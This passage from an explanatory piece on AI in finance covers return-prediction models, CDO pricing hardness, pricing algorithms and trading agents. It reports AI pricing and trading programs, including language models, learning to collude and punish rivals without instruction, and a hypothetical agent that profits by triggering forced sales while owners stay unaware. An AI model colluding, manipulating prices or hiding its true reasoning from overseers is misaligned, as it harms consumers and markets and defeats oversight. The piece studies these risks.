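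He also calculated how well such a regression could do if returns really depended on all 12,000 features. Twelve months of data are enough to determine the true coefficients in only 12 of 12,000 directions. With the noise level from the original paper's examples, the regression could achieve an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the interest rate, divided by volatility) of about 0.02. Even without noise, it could reach only 0.10, while the original paper found about 0.3. If returns did depend on that many features, the regression could not have learned enough from 12 months of data to produce the original result.

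### The authors' answer

Kelly and Malamud, two of the three original authors, replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which depends on how freely those parameters can fit the data. They also discuss how complex models learn from small samples.

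In a test similar to Nagel's scrambling, they gave the regression artificial predictors that changed as slowly as the real ones. The strategy stopped working, which seemed to show that it needed real economic information. Nagel answered that their artificial predictors had constant volatility. Without changes in volatility, the regression could not produce the timing part of volatility-timed momentum, so the strategy would have failed under his explanation too. His argument is stronger on this point because his own test kept those changes and the performance survived.

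Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel's rule is an unfair benchmark because he designed it after seeing their results. The objection matters for investors, since nobody in 1940 had reason to choose that rule. It matters less for whether people can understand the forecasts, because people normally explain a result after seeing it.

Nagel accepts much of the general theory, including that a complex model will often beat a simple one that omits relevant predictors, as long as something restrains the complex model's coefficients. He rejects only the claim that such a model found large gains in a year of market returns.

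### An even simpler account

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, argue that the regression mostly reproduces the plain average of the last 12 returns. They added a constant term that the original regression lacked and repeated the exercise on data from 1931 to 2020. With the original authors' preferred penalty, the strategy's monthly gains and losses had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy based on the average alone.

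They measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom, which shows how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data:

1 + Σ d²/(d² + z)

Here z is the penalty on large coefficients, and each d² measures how much the features vary in one independent direction. Without a penalty, every term of the sum equals 1, so a regression on the 15 original predictors has 16 effective degrees of freedom. With a penalty of a billion, every term is close to 0, and even 1,000 features give a total of about 1. The model then just forecasts the average. Guo and colleagues chose the penalty again each month by testing candidates on the latest return. They chose the largest available penalty almost half the time, and the median model with 12,000 features had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, compared with 16 for the unpenalized regression on 15 predictors.

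The strategy also stopped beating the market long ago. Before 1975 its Sharpe ratio was 0.55, against 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020 it was 0.35, against 0.56 for the market. The strategy based on the average lost its advantage too, falling from 0.52 in the first period to 0.35 in the second.

This account fits the corrected regression better than the original, which had no constant term. The original's correlation with the average strategy was only about 0.5, and the abnormal return left after controlling for that strategy was close to statistical significance. Guo and colleagues explain that the original coefficients absorbed the missing constant. When they subtracted each feature's mean to prevent this, the full-period Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12. That supports their explanation of where the performance came from, but the average strategy still only roughly describes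 what the original model did each month.

Kelly and Malamud, now with Chen, have meanwhile approached the question from the other side. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses a model's failures to estimate how predictable returns really are. Bryzgalova (2026), in a discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, gives the central result as

R²* ≥ (R² + L)/(1 + L)

R² is the share of the variation in returns that the model predicts on new data, and it is negative when the model does worse than its benchmark. L measures how much the model loses by overfitting, and R²* is the share that the best possible model could predict. If R² is −5% and L is 20%, R²* must be at least 0.15/1.20, or 12.5%. A model that looks useless may thus be evidence that returns contain patterns it could not extract, although a trader could not tell from this result what those patterns are.

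### Language models as valuers

A language model instead values a share in the same way that it produces any other text. It divides the text it is given, such as a company's annual report, into fragments of words and represents each fragment as a list of numbers. Many layers combine these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

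The model's answer may look much easier to understand than 12,000 coefficients. The model might write out the constant-growth formula and assume that payments will grow at 4%. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the 4% came from a network with billions of parameters. If the model also gives a reason for the 4%, that reason may not be how it arrived at the number.

Checking such valuations against history is also difficult, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of what happened next. A model trained on text up to 2025 could value a company very well as of 2022 simply because its training data described the company's later success. A fair test uses only events after the model's training ended, which leaves little data for judging a recent model. Many published studies don't report even more basic precautions. Of the 80 studies of language-model trading systems that Xia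 and colleagues examined, 50 reported splitting their data properly by time, and 48 reported guarding against survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist.

Some researchers use a language model to search for trading rules instead of asking it for valuations. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tested one such agent. In five independent runs, the agent found the same family of interpretable strategies, and all five results were profitable on data it had not used. The researchers then scored them with the deflated Sharpe ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy's performance reflects more than luck, given how many strategies were tried. None of the five passed. Even when trading costs were halved or doubled, their scores were no higher than 0.46, compared with about 0.96 for a passive benchmark.

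The agent's strategies were readable from the start, but too little evidence showed that they worked. The 12,000-feature regression had a respectable record before it had a readable explanation. An investor could not have judged from either record whether to expect the profits to continue.

### What it took to find the simple account

The regression shows that a valuation model can have a huge number of parameters and still be understandable to humans. Most of the regression's coefficients had almost no independent effect, and a one-line rule explains much of what it did.

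But finding that rule took specialist work. Nagel's paper came almost three years after the original authors' talk in September 2022. He relied on mathematical results about kernels that computer scientists had published to reduce the computation needed for large data sets. He also had the original authors' replication data. A trading firm's rivals don't have such data, and its supervisor would have to demand it. Even with all this material available, specialists still disagree about whether the model is best described as volatility-timed momentum, the 12-month average or something closer to the volatility of the predictors.

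The explanation is also short largely because the training period was short. In 2024, Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud applied random Fourier features to the characteristics of individual stocks, using 360 months of data in their main analysis. Nagel shows that this model, too, roughly decides how much of a stock to hold by averaging the past returns of stocks with similar characteristics, with less weight on turbulent months. With only 12 months of data, a stock's closest matches would mostly be its own recent past, and the strategy would again look like momentum. With 360 months, the closest matches may be other companies from decades earlier. The strategy performed considerably better with the longer history, which Nagel takes as a sign that it was learning real patterns.

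If 3,000 stocks traded in each of those months, every valuation would draw on more than a million past returns. An analyst could list the 20 returns with the largest weights, which might suggest a reason, but the rest could matter more in total. Sometimes a simple description will still exist. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) points out that a rich model behaves like a simple one when a few combinations of features account for nearly all of the relationship between characteristics and returns. Markets may not be like that, though, and the patterns most worth finding may be ones no short rule captures.

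The derivation also depends on the random first layer. Training never changes its features, so the researcher can write down in advance what makes two months or two companies similar. In an ordinary neural network, training adjusts the first layer too, so the measure of similarity is also fitted to the data. Mathematicians can often still describe very wide networks with a kernel. For other trained networks, an analyst would have to work out what the network treats as similar before she could explain a forecast as Nagel did.

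## Contracts whose value is too hard to compute

Unlike a large neural network, whose rule is hard to read, a contract can have short, public terms and still be hard to value. Suppose a contract contains a 1,000-digit number that the seller made by multiplying two primes. The contract pays out next January if the unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of either prime. The seller knows that the primes end in 3 and 7, so he can price the contract as a bet on unemployment of 3% or 7%. The buyer can't, because nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number. She can tell only that the primes end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, or 9 and 9, because their product ends in 1.

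In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) used a similar contract to introduce the problem, then argued that it can also arise in collateralised debt obligations, which banks actually sell.

### Ten loans and two tranches

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or other debts and pays investors in a fixed order. Suppose a bank pools ten loans, each with a 90% chance of paying 100 and a 10% chance of paying nothing. The bank divides the pool into two claims, called tranches. The senior tranche receives the first 700 paid, and the junior tranche receives the rest. If two borrowers default, the senior tranche gets 700 and the junior tranche gets 100. Senior investors lose money only if at least four borrowers default, which happens about 1.3% of the time if the defaults are independent.

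The senior tranche also protects a buyer who knows less than the bank. Suppose the bank knows that the chance of default is really 15%. The pool is then worth 850 on average instead of 900, but the senior tranche is worth about 694 instead of 699. A buyer who believed the lower default rate would overpay by 50 for the whole pool but only 5 for the senior tranche. Economists therefore saw CDOs as a remedy for the lemons problem, in which buyers distrust a whole market because only the sellers know which goods are bad.

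If all ten borrowers work at the same factory, and either all pay or all default, the pool is still worth 900 on average, but the senior tranche is worth only 630. Investors made a similar mistake before the 2007–08 crisis when they assumed that mortgage defaults were independent. Banks issued more than $500 billion of CDOs in 2006, according to Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), and rating agencies gave many senior tranches their highest grade. Then many American homeowners defaulted together, and holders of supposedly safe tranches took heavy losses. According to *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, this mistake brought down Lehman Brothers and AIG.

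Better models of the housing market might have prevented some of those losses. Arora and colleagues asked whether buyers would be safe even with an exactly correct model.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

In the model, the bank has too many loans for one CDO, so it has to issue many. The loans fall into classes, such as loans to New Jersey borrowers with similar credit scores. A loan in a good class has a 50% chance of paying, and a loan in a "lemon" class never pays. Buyers know these odds and can see which classes supply each CDO, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.

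Suppose 30 of 1,000 classes are lemons, and the bank builds 1,000 CDOs, each containing 100 loans from different classes. Each CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing. Arora and colleagues call this a binary CDO. In a CDO without lemons, about 50 loans default, give or take 5, and the chance of more than 65 defaults is roughly 0.1%.

If the bank assigns the loans at random, each CDO gets about three lemons, and two or three of the 1,000 CDOs fail. If the bank instead puts all 30 lemon classes into the same 100 CDOs, each of those CDOs has 30 certain defaults and about 35 more among its other 70 loans, and nearly half of the 100 fail. The total number of failed CDOs rises to about 46, even though the loans are the same. The bank profits because it still collects what the borrowers pay and owes less to the investors.

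This rigging would be easy to detect by comparing the CDOs in pairs, because two rigged CDOs have about 35 classes in common and two unrigged ones only about 10. A person who spent a minute on each of the 499,500 pairs would need about four working years, but a laptop could compare them all in seconds. A bank with more lemon classes can hide the rigging better by rigging fewer CDOs and putting a different selection of lemons into each, so that no pair looks suspicious.

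### The search for a hidden cluster

To find a well-hidden trap, the buyer has to solve the planted dense subgraph problem. The problem can be drawn as a diagram with a point for every class and every CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. The buyer has to tell whether the lines are random, as in an honest portfolio, or whether the portfolio is rigged so that some group of classes and some group of CDOs have more lines between them than chance would produce.

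With unlimited computing power, she could examine every possible group of classes, but there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose just 30 classes from 1,000. She could also try quicker tests, such as counting how often two CDOs share the same two classes. Arora and colleagues examined the best tests they knew and found a wide range of trap sizes that none of them could detect.

The four researchers proved that buyers can't avoid the loss if no program can tell honest from rigged portfolios in polynomial time, meaning that the program's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the portfolio's size. They did not prove that no such program exists. CITP says the problem is hard because finding the densest subgraph is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for NP-complete problems. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a bank's portfolio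 could be an easy one. Boaz Barak, one of the four, replied under the post that they had made a stronger assumption, that the problem is hard on average for exactly the portfolios in their model.

The evidence for such assumptions is good but indirect. The best-known related problem is detecting a planted clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another inside a random graph of n points. According to *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025), exhaustive search can detect a clique of more than 2 log₂ n points, while all known polynomial-time tests fail when the clique is much smaller than √n. In a graph of a million points, the gap between these two thresholds runs from about 40 to about 1,000 points.

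Researchers also prove that whole families of methods fail, especially low-degree polynomials, which in effect count small patterns of lines. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) lists the planted dense subgraph among the problems for which this approach has correctly predicted what fast algorithms can do. But the approach is fallible, and *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one strong version of the conjecture behind it. Cryptographers rely on similar unproved assumptions, and some have proposed an encryption system based partly on the planted dense subgraph problem.

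### What the buyer loses

In the main example of Arora and colleagues, there are at most 2n lemon classes. A good class pays 1/2 on average, so a buyer who purchased all the loans directly would lose at most n to the lemons. If she buys binary CDOs that the bank assembled at random, she loses only a small fraction of n. If the bank has planted a trap, which she cannot detect in advance, she can lose more than 4n, over four times what she would lose by buying the loans directly.

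With N classes and M CDOs of D loans each, the loss on binary CDOs is roughly

n × N/(M√D) if the buyer can rule out a trap

n × √(N/M) if she can't

For example, with 16 times as many classes as CDOs and 2,500 loans in each CDO, the formulas give 0.32n and 4n. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the true amounts could differ considerably.

The losses are much smaller for ordinary tranches, whose investors lose a little more with each further default instead of losing everything at once. With the same numbers, a trap raises the buyer's loss from about 0.006n to about 0.08n, which is over ten times as much but still far less than if she had bought the loans directly. The largest losses therefore require all-or-nothing payments, and the very largest come from binary CDOs built from other binary CDOs, where the buyer can lose nearly the whole promised payment.

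Honest banks lose money too, because a buyer who can't rule out a trap will pay as if there were one. Arora and colleagues worked out a case in which the bank needs cash and values a dollar of loans at only 90 cents. With an average number of lemons, the bank loses 2.34% of what a lemon-free portfolio would be worth if buyers can check its CDOs, and 8.54% if they can't. Selling the loans directly would cost it 6.23%, so if buyers can't check, the bank would do better not to create CDOs.

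If lemons always default, the buyer can identify them after the losses and look for the CDOs that contain too many. But suppose the default rate ranges from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Half of the good classes then look just like lemons, and the buyer may be sure that the bank cheated but still be unable to find the rigged CDOs. In their talk *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the researchers concluded that she would have no apparent way to prove the cheating in court, though this depends on a further unproved assumption. They accepted that concern for its reputation could deter a bank from cheating, but noted that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had admitted in 2008 that he had trusted banks' self-interest too much.

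### Restricting the contracts

An honest bank can't easily prove that its portfolio is free of traps, because computer scientists know no general way to give a short proof that a graph has no dense subgraph. Zuckerman gets around this by starting with a graph that mathematicians can construct and prove has no dense subgraph. A regulator could require banks to assemble their CDOs according to such a graph, or banks could do so voluntarily to attract buyers. The bank would still decide which loan goes where, but no arrangement would let it concentrate the lemons much. Buyers would only have to check that the bank had followed the published plan.

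Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which every small group of loans is spread over many CDOs. Suppose each loan counts towards 10 CDOs, which is possible when the CDOs are bets on the loans and do not own them. If there are 50 lemons, each worth 0.5 less than a good loan, they fill 500 places and can reduce the total value of the CDOs by 250. Suppose also that the plan guarantees that at least 450 CDOs will contain exactly one lemon, wherever the bank puts them. That leaves at most 50 places for clustering, and Zuckerman's theorem implies that rearranging the lemons can change the total value of any one tranche across all the CDOs by at most 25. The lemons still do harm, but the bank gains little by choosing where to put them.

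Real plans would fall well short of this example. For a million loans and a million CDOs, Zuckerman's explicit construction guarantees an improvement only when there is a single lemon, which can't form a cluster. The guarantee becomes useful only for far larger collections. A random plan would usually spread lemons much better, but nobody knows an efficient way to verify that a particular plan does. Zuckerman also left open the case of CDOs built from other CDOs, where the danger is greatest.

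Arora and colleagues mention a simpler safeguard, in which a trusted public authority supplies the random numbers that assign the loans. The bank must have no say in the draw. Zuckerman points out that if the assignment depended on the time of day, for example, the bank could try different times until it got an assignment that suited it. Both remedies limit what the bank may sell, so the buyer never has to search an arbitrary portfolio for a trap.

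### What AI can and can't value

A computer can easily compare 499,500 pairs of CDOs, which is very hard for a person. AI can take on more work that is hard for people, such as reading thousands of pages of contracts and extracting the details that a pricing program needs. But a trained model is also a program, so if no fast program can find a well-hidden trap, no trained model can find it quickly either. An AI system might discover a faster algorithm, as a mathematician might, but that would mean the assumption that no fast program exists was false.

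The theory describes how the computation grows as portfolios get larger, but not whether a portfolio of a given size is too hard to value. Keith Irwin, a commenter on the CITP post, objected that the researchers had not estimated the computing time for CDOs of realistic size, and that buyers might manage with an approximate value. Barak conceded that they had not thoroughly studied the derivatives actually on the market, though he expected real-world complications to make valuation harder. Irwin's point about approximation is weaker because, if the theory's assumption holds, any fast method gives honest and rigged portfolios nearly the same value on average, even though their true values are far apart.

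Harari predicts that AI will create financial instruments beyond human understanding. This would require contracts that are too hard for people with ordinary software to value, but not too hard for AI. Such contracts may well be possible. A bond whose payments depended on the wording of a million insurance claims might be one, though people could still check a sample of the claims.

AI loses its advantage when a contract is too hard for any computer to value. An AI system could build a portfolio with a flaw that no other AI could find, but so could a banker with a list of bad loans and some random numbers. Either would know the portfolio's value only because of a secret that the buyer lacked. Without a secret, the designer may also be unable to value the contract, as with options on other options. Braverman and Pasricha showed in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (2014)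 that, in one version of their model, the work of pricing these options grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer multiplied the work by ten, six layers would multiply it by a million for both the issuer and the buyer.

None of these studies documents a real instrument that only AI can value, or a real CDO with a trap that was too hard to detect by computation. Such a trap would be difficult to find in historical data, since there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades. The best-known allegation of rigging involves a much simpler method. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs worked with John Paulson, an investor betting against mortgages, to choose particularly bad ones for a CDO called Abacus. According to the shorter magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, two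 European banks that bought tranches lost almost $1 billion within a few months. The banks did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and could not have found out with more computing power.

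## Prices set by many algorithms learning from one another

Goldman knew what the buyers of Abacus did not, but in other cases no participant knows why a price is what it is, even though every rule behind it is short. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of a textbook about flies listed on Amazon for more than a million dollars each. He explained the cause in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Every day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because the second seller had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in.

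Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they multiply both prices by about 1.268 a day, so a book that starts at $100 passes a million dollars after 39 days. Presumably nobody paid that much, so these were only asking prices. Neither seller chose them, and neither could have found the cause by reading only its own program, though anyone who had both rules could easily explain the result.

The flies book had fixed rules. When programs learn from their results, each one's rule also changes in response to the others.

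### Learning from profit

Many experiments on this problem use Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action a in state s. After each action, the program updates one entry:

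Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, and s′ is the state it now faces. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the row for that state. The discount factor δ makes later profits count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose the old entry is 10, the program earns a profit of 1, and the best entry for the next state is 12. With δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there:

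0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 10.24

The program usually takes the action with the highest entry. Occasionally it picks one at random, because otherwise it would keep passing over good actions whose entries are too low. Designers usually make these random choices less frequent over time.

A Q-learning program needs no theory of demand or information about who its rivals are. Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly mild conditions, its table will approach the correct values if the market around it never changes. The proof does not cover two programs learning at once, because each keeps changing the market the other faces.

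### How two programs avoided a price war

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete as sellers of similar products. Each program could choose from 15 prices, and its state consisted of the two prices from the previous round. Each therefore had 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries, tiny next to a neural network.

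In their main example, each product costs 1 to make. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured how close the programs came to monopoly with a ratio they called the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

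The programs typically ended up with a profit gain of 70% to 90%. At 85%, each earns about 0.32 a round.

The programs might have failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers ran a further test. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. Economists call this kind of retaliatory price cut a punishment, and human cartels use the threat of one to stop members from undercutting each other. Nobody had told the programs to punish, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

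Even a short punishment can make undercutting unprofitable. When both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns about 0.34 per round. A seller that undercuts as profitably as possible earns about 0.41 that round. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for one round, the undercutter's discounted profit over the two rounds is about 0.62, compared with about 0.66 if it had kept the monopoly price.

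Profits also fell when the researchers made the programs put less weight on future profits. This fits this explanation, since the threat of lower profits later only deters a seller that gives them some weight. Adding competitors also lowered the profit gain, but it was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

One program's table shows how it responds to a price cut, but a person would also need the other program's table to know whether that response keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues had both tables and could rerun the market with one price changed, whereas a seller in a real market has only its own program.

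### Whether the result carries over to real shops

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would take almost 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and its competitors, costs and customers would change in that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but then the program would learn to deal with simulated rivals.

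Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They took programs that had learned to charge high prices together and matched them with programs from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down, because each program had adapted too closely to the rival it had trained with. Restricting the strategies that the programs could learn made collusion more robust. So firms that train their programs separately would probably find it harder to collude than the original experiment suggests, unless they design the programs in similar ways.

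The result also depends on how a program learns. A basic program updates only the entry for the price it charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared basic programs with ones that also calculated what the other prices would have earned and updated those entries too. The second kind set prices much closer to the competitive level. But a firm might still choose the basic kind if it made more money.

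### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report their price changes to the authorities, which gives economists unusually detailed data. Automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for stations that had suddenly begun to change prices more often, change them by different amounts, or respond faster to rivals.

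Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9% at stations with local competitors but had no effect at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

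Better forecasts of demand don't easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped a lone station too. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, perhaps because the programs needed that long to learn. But Assad and colleagues could not see inside the software, so they could not check whether it punished price cuts or learned at all.

Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast programs can also keep prices high without learning. A station owner who knows that a rival's program will match any price cut within minutes has little reason to cut, because doing so would win few customers. The two stations might also have bought their software from the same supplier, a concern raised in the American litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software. The German data are good evidence that pricing programs can weaken competition,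 but much weaker evidence that they do so in the way Calvano and colleagues observed.

### Language models as sellers

A language model's training text already covers price wars, so the model doesn't need half a million rounds to learn that they are bad for both sellers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put such models into a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. In each round, a model received the recent prices, its own profits and the notes it had written in earlier rounds. It then chose a price and updated the notes.

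The researchers instructed the models to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, the models had reached prices well above the competitive level. The researchers also compared two versions of the instructions. The version that included a reminder that undercutting a competitor typically increases sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper who wrote either version would probably consider it harmless.

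The models' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war, which makes this outcome look easier to explain than one from a Q-table. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its price, so the researchers also tested how concern about price wars affected the models' choices. They concluded that it contributed to the high prices.

This experiment largely answers the objection about training time, but not the objection that the market is too simple, since the models still faced a fixed set of rivals and constant demand.

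### Traders who hold back

In an asset market, traders who know more than others can profit by colluding to trade less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 110, while its price is 100. Every share that either of them buys raises the price by 1, so if they buy x and y shares, the first trader's profit is

x × (10 − x − y)

If each trader maximises her own profit, each buys 3.33 shares and earns 11.1, and the price rises to 106.67. If both buy only 2.5 shares, each earns 12.5 and the price rises only to 105. The price then reflects less of what they know, so everyone who relies on it is worse informed.

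Each trader also has an incentive to cheat. If one buys 3.75 shares while the other keeps to 2.5, the first earns about 14.1.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, examined whether learning programs would act on that incentive. Their market builds on a standard 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, informed speculators know what the asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker sets the price from the total of the orders, without knowing who sent each one. Dou and colleagues replaced the informed speculators with Q-learning programs.

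Hall notes in his account of the study that, in some conditions, these programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would. They did this in two quite different ways, depending on the amount of noise.

When there was little noise trading, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. A program can see the price but not its rival's orders. In the example above, the price should stop at 105 if both traders hold back, and it reaches 106.25 if one of them cheats. If noise traders usually move the price by only 0.2, a gap of 1.25 reveals the cheating. The other program then trades aggressively for a while, which reduces both programs' profits, and later returns to holding back. But if noise traders usually move the price by 5, a gap of 1.25 could easily be noise, so a threat based on it would not work.

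In noisy markets the programs still made excessive profits, because they had learned to trade too cautiously. Suppose aggressive trading earns either 24 or 0, depending on the noise, and averages 12, while cautious trading always earns 10. Suppose also that the program ignores the future, that α is 0.1, and that its table starts with the correct values, 12 and 10. If aggressive trading earns 0 twice in a row, its entry falls from 12 to 10.8 and then to 9.72, which is below the entry for cautious trading. Once the program has stopped experimenting, it will always trade cautiously and so never correct the low entry for aggressive trading.

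Good luck does not have this effect. If two good rounds push the entry for aggressive trading too high, the program keeps trading aggressively, and later results bring the entry back down. Mistakes that favour caution therefore persist, while the others are corrected. When every program drifts towards caution, they all profit, although none of them is enforcing the restraint.

An investigator who looked for punishments, as Calvano and colleagues did, would find them in the quiet market but miss the problem in the noisy one, although the harm is similar in both. Hall reports that prices contained less information and that the market became less liquid, making it harder to trade without moving the price.

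In the simulated market, only the programs can learn what the asset is worth, an advantage that real traders seldom have. In the example above, a third informed trader who competed would make holding back much less profitable for the other two. If all three competed, the price would rise to 107.50, closer to the true value than it would be with two competing traders. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning suggests that high profits should attract additional informed traders, as long as the information is not too expensive. The study is most relevant to markets where only a few firms have the data or speed to know more than everyone else.

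### Flo

Besides Val, the value trader, Hall imagined a second program called Flo, which does flow analysis. Flo resembles a human trader who has studied psychology and the constraints other investors face, and who thinks traders who care only about fundamental value are hopelessly naive.

Some programs already do a simple version of this. High-frequency traders try to predict other traders' next orders from the order book, or send small orders to see how the market reacts. In what Hall calls back-running, a program trades against a large investor's orders, then switches to the investor's side when it detects that more are coming.

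Flo would go further because it would use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, in a market full of other learning programs. Hall expects such programs to collude without intending to, since cooperation is often the most profitable strategy when the same players meet repeatedly. They might also develop ways of communicating that people could not interpret, and they could influence one another's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. Punishing another program for undercutting is a simple example, since it lowers the value recorded for undercutting in that program's table.

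Hall worries more that Flo might learn to profit from instability. Suppose a share trades at 100, and many funds have rules that force them to sell if it falls to 97. Flo sells at an average of 98.50 until the price reaches 97. The funds' forced sales then push the price down to 94, and Flo buys its shares back at 95, making 3.50 on each. The company's prospects have not changed. Each fund manager could truthfully say that she sold because of a risk limit, and Flo's owner would know only that the program had made money.

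This strategy might never appear on an ordinary day, so the owner could test Flo for months without seeing it. Human traders can have the same incentive, as Hall acknowledges, and laws against market abuse already apply to them. But a human trader who deliberately uses such a strategy knows what she is doing, and investigators can look for evidence of her intent.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, reach a similar conclusion from studying financial crises. They point out that in finance one trader's action often makes the same action more attractive to others, as when a few sales start a rush to sell. Programs that learn from one another could exploit this and end up manipulating prices or forming cartels. Danielsson and Uthemann think such behaviour would be hard to identify in advance because AI would easily evade oversight.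 The simulations provide stronger evidence that such behaviour can arise than that it is hard to identify in advance. The programs of Calvano and colleagues did not conceal their punishments, and a simple test exposed them.

Central bankers have continued to raise the subject. Hall gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Five days later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also named collusion and manipulation among the risks of AI in trading (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

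### Do language models produce bubbles?

Researchers have already put language models into small artificial markets to see what prices emerge. Economists have long run such markets with people, who often bid an asset far above its fundamental value and then panic, even when they could calculate that value. For example, if a share pays an average of 0.70 a round forever and cash earns 5% a round, the share's fundamental value is 0.70/0.05 = 14.

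In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with language models as the traders. The models mostly priced the asset near its fundamental value and produced much weaker bubbles than people do. This held whether the traders were copies of one model or different models. The models may have done well partly because their training data included descriptions of such experiments, which are famous in economics. Unlike a real share, the asset in these experiments has a known average payment.

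Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, obtained less rational behaviour in markets where each participant forecasts the price and the forecasts then determine it. In a standard version of such a market, the fundamental value is 60 and the price, apart from small random shocks, is

60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.52. The forecasts look almost right, so nobody has much reason to change them. If participants repeat the latest price as their next forecast, the error takes about 14 rounds to halve. Economists call this positive feedback, and it is typical of assets, which people buy because they expect the price to rise. With negative feedback, the plus sign in front of 20/21 becomes a minus, so a forecast of 70 leads to a price of 50.48 and everyone sees at once that they were wrong. Goods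 such as wheat behave more like this, since farmers who expect a high price grow more, which pushes the price down.

People in these experiments usually find the fundamental value quickly under negative feedback and drift around it under positive feedback. The language models reproduced this broad difference when the researchers let them remember three earlier rounds and set them to give varied answers. They did not simply calculate the rational price. The two experiments probably had different results because the traders in the first could work out what the asset was worth, while the forecasters in the second had to rely mainly on past prices, as investors often do.

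Whether language models make prices more or less sensible also depends partly on the instructions their owners give them. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told some models to act as value investors, others to follow trends and others to make a market. The models kept to these roles, and the resulting market had both bubbles and periods when the price moved towards fundamental value.

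Two studies, one by Henning and colleagues and one by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that language models behaved more alike than people do. That is dangerous in a market with positive feedback, because nobody is left to bet against a shared mistake. Different models may still behave quite differently, as Grok and Qwen did in the Alpha Arena contest. In June 2026, The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that the Bank of England was studying whether agents would herd, together with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank.

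### What trading firms use now

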